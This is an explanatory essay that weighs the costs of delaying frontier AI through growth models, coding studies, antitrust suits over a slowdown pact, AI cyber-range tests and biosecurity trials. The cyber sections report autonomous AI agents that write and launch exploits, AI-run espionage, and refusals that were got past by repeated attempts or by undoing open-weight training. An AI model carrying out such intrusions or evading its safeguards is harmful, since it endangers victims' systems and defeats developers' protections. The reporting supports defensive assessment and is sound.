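Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Work that can be done remotely at a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple output if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends more on the elasticity of substitution than on how good the models become.

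The formula holds the set of automated tasks fixed, but that set grows over decades, and the effect of its growth is the best historical evidence in the case against slowing AI. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023. Better machines for the old tasks would have contributed little, because people would still have been doing everything else. The estimate is preliminary and rests partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms automated and when. With a lower σ, it falls to 57%. The estimated loss from a 73-year freeze is also weak evidence for the effect of a one-month delay, after which automation would resume.

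Their model also lets AI automate research, which produces new ideas that lead to more automation. They run it in two versions. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is not a literal forecast, but it shows how much growth depends on whether the last essential tasks can be automated.

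If AI permanently raises the growth rate, an economy that starts late never catches up. In the slower scenario, AI adds an average of about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth until 2060, so starting a year late would reduce income in a $30 trillion economy by roughly $100 billion a year. If growth instead rises from 2% to 6%, a one-year delay makes income nearly 4% lower in every later year. That is more than $1 trillion a year at the economy's current size, and the loss increases as the economy grows.

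*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between AI researchers and economists to weak links, the tasks that hold back output when AI speeds up the others. People who expect explosive growth think that capable enough systems would take over these tasks too, for example by designing better robots. Research also has weak links, such as the wait for patients in drug trials. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, the economist Benjamin Jones thinks they could limit how much AI adds to the supply of ideas.

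Weak links may also make the dangers of AI arrive sooner and its benefits later. An economic boom requires machines to take over nearly every link in the chain, but an attacker has to break only one. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If Jones is right, the early years of rapid progress could bring much of the risk but little of the income.

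### More code than software

Programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so software is a good place to look for weak links in practice. AI usually raises productivity on individual tasks by 20 to 60% in controlled studies and by 15 to 30% in most workplace experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These experiments can show that AI caused the gain, because researchers decide who gets the tool, but they rarely show whether the employer sold more.

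*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, so the company reached its target after ten months.

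Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the gain is 42% in the simplest model. It falls to between 14 and 18% when adopters are compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, and neither of these estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these stricter methods understate a gain that grows with use.

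Human review did not keep up at this company. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewed a growing share. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, though some defects take longer to surface. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The study can show that programmers at a company unusually keen on AI submitted more work, and that the work wasn't merely split into smaller pieces, but it can't show what the extra code was worth.

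*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI tools affect both the writing and the release of software. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools available by 2026, developers saved 180% more sets of changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the versions that people can install.

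They then checked four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones, but the data don't show which.

The year-earlier comparison avoids using a control group of developers who have quietly adopted AI, but it assumes that nothing else changed much between the two years. Demirer and colleagues tested this assumption partly by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They can't see most of the software companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie. They also warn that results from software may not carry over to other industries.

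Both studies suggest that delaying faster coding by a month would cost much less than a month of the headline gains. The loss from delaying the next model depends on what it improves. If it only writes more code for the same overworked reviewers, the loss is small. If companies can trust its code without checking every change, review is no longer the bottleneck and the loss is large. The GitHub figures partly support the case for speed, because better models did lead to more finished software, though releases grew far less than the amount of code. Early tools that completed a programmer's line of code raised releases by 10%, and the agents that followed brought the total increase to 30%.

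### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

A slowdown could also weaken competition among AI laboratories, allowing them to charge customers more. Some of the extra money would be a transfer from customers to shareholders, but firms that used less AI because of the higher price would also produce less.

David Bellamy told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today will dominate the market (WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). He works at the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former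 member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Bellamy and Frosst have an obvious interest in the outcome, as do the leaders who propose the slowdown while OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to go public.

Bellamy's argument works against a freeze that binds everyone, because it would preserve his institute's six-month gap. But a limit could apply only to frontier developers, as in the congressional draft with its $500 million revenue threshold. If a rule held the best models at their present level and left everyone else free, a developer six months behind could catch up in about six months, and customers would have more models of similar quality. Such a rule would address the complaint about capability better than the complaint about money, because the leaders would keep their data centres and customers, and a challenger could match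 them but not overtake them. More companies would also have frontier models, which is a problem if the limit is meant to improve security.

If competing AI companies agree among themselves to limit development, they may break antitrust law even if their motives are good, which is why Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".

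Other officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares the question with a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department reassured companies that want to share technical information about cyber threats. That precedent would help laboratories warn each other about a rogue agent, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them, which a joint slowdown would require.

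On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down, making the subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before starting work on safety assurances.

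The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also don't oppose asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their case is therefore against private coordination, and winning it would not prevent a slowdown required by law. To win, they would have to prove that the leaders' public approval of an essay amounts to an agreement, and that the agreement slowed something their subscriptions pay for.

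SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge refused to let it split off. The decision did not settle whether the companies broke the law. The same month, four non-profit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop these four companies and Meta from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

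## Cyberattack and cyberdefence: who gains from faster progress

Slowing AI development would delay cures and income, but its effect on cyber security could be good or bad, because attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws in software. Which side gains more from faster progress depends largely on how long fixes take to reach the computers that need them.

### From a flaw to an installed repair

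A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets an intruder do something the owner did not mean to allow. Once someone discovers it, an attacker can prepare an exploit, which is a working way to use the flaw, and the software's maker can prepare a patch, which corrects it. An attacker can use the exploit as soon as it works, but the patch protects a system only after the maker has distributed it and the owner has installed it.

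Attackers sometimes find a flaw before the software's maker does. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that a spying group with suspected links to China exploited a zero-day in vCenter, VMware's server-management software, for more than two months before a patch came out.

If defenders find the flaw first, they normally keep it quiet while the maker works on a patch. By convention they publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 45 days give users time to install the patch. But attackers can learn from the patch itself that there was a flaw and roughly where to look, so users need to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

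AI has made the early steps much faster for both sides. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By mid-November 2026 Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes that year, compared with about 100 a month in 2025 (Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026)). On the attackers' side, TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in a print server, starting four days after the flaws were disclosed. The attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and list the targets.

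Installation has not sped up in the same way. An administrator has to find every copy of the software, test whether the new version breaks something else, and choose a time when the system can be down. In November 2026 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Java, which runs a great deal of business software. To fix it, owners had to replace Java everywhere it was embedded, and Hackaday notes that the scanners many companies rely on would not find it. Canonical, the maker of the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its own engineers have finished checking them, which saves time but leaves the testing to the customers.

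Owners don't have to install every patch equally fast. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only around 200 were on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. A hospital that fixes these first removes much of its risk with a small share of the work. But the list only covers attacks that someone has already noticed, and the time to respond can be short. When the government added a flaw in a remote login program in November, it gave federal agencies three days to patch it.

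### Tests of AI attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs AI models to take them over. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to gain full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would take 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

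In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that improvement could easily be luck, but the new version also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. No one was defending either range, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results therefore apply to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

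AISI measures the speed of progress with a larger set of separate tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert and then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this was 16 minutes. If the length doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At the 4.7-month rate, delaying the frontier by one month would make the longest tasks the best models can handle about 14% shorter than they would be without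 the delay.

These estimates are rough because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. However, the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual release. The newest models solve nearly all of the longest tasks, so this method can no longer measure how good they are.

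AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has strong access controls and automatic protection on its machines, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two Astra models solved it in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

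Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to respond. A setup mistake let the models reach internal services from the start, which they should have had to work to reach. The network was also small and entirely on the simulated company's own premises, which is unusual now. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The faults in the test make it hard to say how a real company would fare, but they matter less for comparing models, since GPT-5.6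 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed every time.

OpenAI had reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. Its safety rules define a Critical level of cyber capability, above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the first Critical model. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in its training data. So the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

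OpenAI assessed its own model, and it had incentives both for and against a Critical label. The label advertises how capable the model is, but it also obliges OpenAI to add safeguards and restrict sales. AISI's result in December makes the label more believable.

### Attacks by people who use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US military, adds that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. It says AI does much of the intrusion and people step in only for critical decisions.

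A year after Anthropic's report, Google found that some attackers had removed the remaining human involvement from their attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warns that attackers are moving from prompting chatbots to deploying systems of several agents. One such system watched for new patches to popular web applications, worked out the flaws they fixed, and then wrote and launched exploits without a human operator (Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026)). Google discovered it on an unsecured server, alongside data stolen from victims.

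The system exploited flaws that already had patches, so organisations that had installed the patches were safe from it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google doesn't give the number of victims or establish that the stolen data came from the system's own exploits. Google also says that such attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them, but it expects the tools to become stealthier.

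Several counts of attacks have risen. Google recorded 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Neither figure isolates AI's contribution, because defenders are also finding more by looking harder, and publicity may have made victims quicker to suspect AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals much.

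Restricting who may buy a model doesn't keep every criminal away from it. In 2026 Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, handled several cases in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account and used its AI models at the company's expense. The worst bills reached $1 million, and the attackers resold the access. Stealing access is still harder than opening an ordinary account, and the owner can cut the attacker off once the bill arrives.

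### The claim that speed favours defence

People who think faster progress helps defenders argue that it does so when defenders get each new model first. The team maintaining a browser or a bank's payment system can then find and repair flaws while attackers are still using something weaker, leaving little to exploit once attackers get an equal model. Developers can also check new code before releasing it, so that fewer flaws reach users. Anthropic expects important software to end up far safer than it is today. It gave the same reasoning for Glasswing, its programme of early access for defenders, and added that models like Mythos Preview would soon exist elsewhere.

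Let h be the head start, meaning the months between the day defenders get a model and the day attackers get an equal one. Let r be the months a defender needs to find a flaw, obtain a patch and install it. Then

months of exposure = r − h, or zero if r is smaller than h

With a five-month head start, an organisation that needs three months to secure its systems finishes two months before attackers catch up, but one that needs nine months is exposed for four months.

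| Time to repair | Exposure with a 4-month head start | With 5 months | With 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | 1 month | None |
| 9 months | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |

Suppose the slow organisation's nine months consist of half a month to find the flaw, half a month to write the patch and eight months to install it. If AI made finding the flaw and writing the patch instantaneous, the organisation would still need eight months and be exposed for three of them. Halving the installation time instead would cut the total to five months and eliminate the exposure.

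The formula is too favourable to defenders because it assumes that attackers can't find the flaw until they have an equal model, whereas a published patch points them towards it. In this example the patch appears after one month. The slow organisation could then be exposed for eight months, and the fast one for two, to anyone able to turn a patch into an attack. Google's discovery suggests that this no longer takes much skill. A head start helps most where patches are installed almost as soon as they are released, either because the maker installs them itself, as with a cloud service, or because the software updates automatically, as browsers usually do.

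### What early access has achieved

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Anthropic didn't give a total for repairs across the partners in its May account. Mozilla's 271 fixes are the clearest success, and they reached users through an ordinary browser update.

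Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers and whose code anyone can read. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

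Six weeks was too short for a fair test. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November, nearly seven months after the launch, Anthropic's public ledger had 37,966 findings, with 217 listed as fixed. In the last two of those months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The ledger almost certainly undercounts repairs. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, traced 442 entries in the public catalogue to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that in September Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its own dashboard, while the ledger showed 202. The ledger also leaves out code that partners own and repair themselves. But even 442 repairs would be little more than 1% of the findings.

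Many of the rest may matter less than their number suggests. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, judged six to be minor and were still assessing nine. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, possibly because the flaws were not very useful to them or because they were repaired in time.

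Repair goes faster when the owner of the code does it. In three weeks, companies used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. This weakens the defensive case for speed, because companies that still have old flaws to repair with existing models would lose little by waiting for the next model. To address the bottleneck in repair, Anthropic plans to move its support steadily from finding vulnerabilities to reporting and fixing them and getting the patches installed, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

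It is also unclear how much of a head start the partners had. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and he objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). In April, Mythos Preview was well ahead in AISI's tests of carrying out whole attacks, but that is a different skill. Between September and November the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600, so other people were evidently finding many of the same flaws. Those people reported the flaws, whereas an attacker with the same tools would have kept them secret.

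OpenAI's version of staged access is Daybreak. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, a small group of testers received its advanced cyber functions first, with other defenders to follow through a tier called Daybreak Blue. *Path to Astra* explains who gets access but doesn't report how many flaws have been repaired through the programme, so its benefit is unknown. For everyone else, OpenAI relies on refusals and on filters that check users' requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who keeps trying could still get past the model, so the filters and account bans matter, but OpenAI admits they will also block some legitimate defensive work.

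### Old equipment and small organisations

A head start doesn't help the owner of a device that will never be patched. In November 2026 SonicWall told customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately. The energy industry still uses systems never designed to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, and older industrial equipment may be unable to run modern protections. The NCSC now advises organisations to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them, and to deal with vulnerabilities in the others within hours instead of days.

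A manufacturer can sometimes extend the life of old equipment by continuing to provide security updates. Hackaday reports that Microsoft will do this for free for Windows 10 until October 2027. Other machines can only be replaced, which may take years, and a one-month slowdown in AI development would give their owners one more month to do it. That would help somewhat, but only if owners used the month to replace equipment instead of putting off the purchase.

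Small organisations may run modern software for which patches exist but have nobody whose job is to install them. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, where security tends to be weaker. A local dentist is not a Glasswing partner, and benefits only if the makers of the practice's software fix it and the updates arrive automatically. Cloud services make this easier because the provider can fix one system for thousands of customers, but they also give attackers a more valuable target. An attacker who exploited a flaw at Optimizely, which runs experiments on its customers' websites, was able to plant malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and Zoom.

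Many intrusions don't need a software flaw. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, remote services, phishing or misuse of valid accounts. Patching does little about the last two. Models may still help with some of these weaknesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes letting models search the institute's own cloud systems for insecure settings, which an owner can often correct without waiting for a patch. A small firm would still need someone to read the results and act on them.

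### Models that anyone can download

Staged access works only until an equally capable open-weight model appears. People who download such a model can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, a few repeated attempts got past the refusals.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag between closed and open-weight models by comparing each open model's release date with that of the closed model it matched. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on individual cyber tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, but AISI is less confident in this comparison because it used only a few networks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

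Open-weight models are cheaper too. A long run in a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made less progress. An attacker who can afford many attempts may accept a weaker model.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months also held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump, so the real lag could be longer. But by November, Anthropic's ledger still listed only 217 open-source fixes. On these figures, the head start gave Mozilla enough time, but not most volunteer maintainers or the people who then had to install their patches.

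How a slowdown affects defenders' head start depends on who slows down. Suppose a closed model is due in January and an equally capable open-weight model in June. If only the closed developer waits a month, defenders get the model in February and their head start shrinks from five months to four, unless the open-weight developer learns from the closed model and so is delayed too. If both wait a month, the head start remains five months, and defenders gain an extra month to install patches for flaws that existing models have already found. If the closed developer finishes in January and gives the model only to defenders, they keep the full five months, but their head start still ends when the open-weight model arrives in June.

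## Biology: the same capability for medicine and for weapons

A browser maker can fix a flaw on millions of computers within days, but protecting people from an engineered virus would take much longer. Health services would have to notice the outbreak, and then a company would have to design a vaccine, test it in people and make billions of doses. Designing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took only days, so a faster design would have saved little time.

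Good uses are also harder to separate from bad ones in biology. Vaccine researchers need to know how a virus enters cells and how to grow it, and a weapon maker would want much of the same knowledge. Practical laboratory skill is dual-use too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, and that the system cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40% over six rounds of experiments. A model that is good at running experiments is valuable to a drug company and could also be valuable to a weapon maker.

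Governments can prepare some defences before an outbreak. They can stockpile masks, which work against airborne germs nobody has identified yet, and monitor waste water for new germs. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's potential to strengthen biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. But stockpiling masks depends more on government budgets than on the next AI model.

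### Good on paper, less good in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using AI scored 28%, slightly better than the experts but far below the 55 to 61% that the latest models scored on their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI helped novices outperform experts on computer-based tasks, despite the models' safeguards.

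Making a virus takes more than answering questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a fully equipped laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instruction beyond safety and AI training.

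The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, about six days sooner than the 55.3% who succeeded without it. But the models often recommended the wrong materials for another task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

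Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their chances.

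The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a review by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models in the trial had frequently given wrong advice, and 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of the reason novices failed, newer models could help them more, even if the novices' manual skills are no better.

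Newer models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. This weakness probably protects more against new kinds of weapons, which require original research, than against known ones.

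In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 27% of people with AI would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the furthest off. After learning the result, respondents expected 7% to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models.

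### Developers' own thresholds

OpenAI classifies its leading models as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known and novel biological and chemical weapons, and judges that its models have reached only the threshold for known weapons. The distinction matters for defence because there may be no vaccine or treatment for a novel pathogen.

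These judgments are precautionary. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That is a weaker claim than saying the models do help, and it is compatible with the trial's results, which didn't rule out substantial help either.

The companies classify their own models, though outsiders have checked some of the evidence. AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria. SecureBio's test and the trial by Hong and colleagues also come from outside the companies, but one of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it. None of these tests settles whether a model has crossed a threshold.

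### From uplift to expected deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test. Most did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

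Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold. But the laboratory trial, which included o3, found no clear gain from using the models. After hearing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' respondents lowered their median estimate of a similar risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. The laboratory result deserves more weight than the test score because an attacker would have to do the work, not just describe it.

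*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect of much greater uplift, in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering students to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, or about 10,000 expected deaths a year. In another version of the report, the chance rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional deaths a year.

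If a one-month delay at the frontier put off this danger by a month, it would save 800 to 1,000 lives on average. The same delay could lead to about 2,600 deaths by making new medicines arrive later, even if new models find drug leads only somewhat faster. On these rough figures the case against delay is stronger, but an average is of little use for judging a danger that consists mostly of rare and enormous disasters.

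### The returns to science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighs the health and income that faster science brings against the chance that it also brings engineered pandemics sooner. He introduces the method with a hypothetical parent who can pause science for a year. The parent's child will be born just as small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses, and from then on everyone has an additional chance d of dying each year. Pausing science would spare the child one year of that added risk.

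If a lifetime of welfare is worth U, the year of science costs 2dU, because a child who dies will also never have the grandchild. The benefits take so long to arrive that only the grandchild receives them. They raise the grandchild's lifetime welfare by a proportion x through higher income and y through longer life. Science should go ahead if

2dU < (x + y)U, or d < (x + y) / 2

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%. He values that rise at 0.0025 units and a healthy year of life at 2 units, so the income gain is worth 0.125% of a healthy year (x). Life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and has been rising by 0.338 years annually. He credits science with 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years, which is 0.26% of life expectancy (y). The break-even danger is therefore about 0.19% a year.

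His full models add up the welfare of all present and future people. In them, discoveries take 20 years to become technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, while a pandemic spreads within weeks or months. He also discounts the future by 2% a year, to allow for the chance that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. Even so, the break-even danger only falls to between 0.13 and 0.15% a year. At the present population, that is 11 to 12 million deaths a year, slightly more than the excess deaths in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

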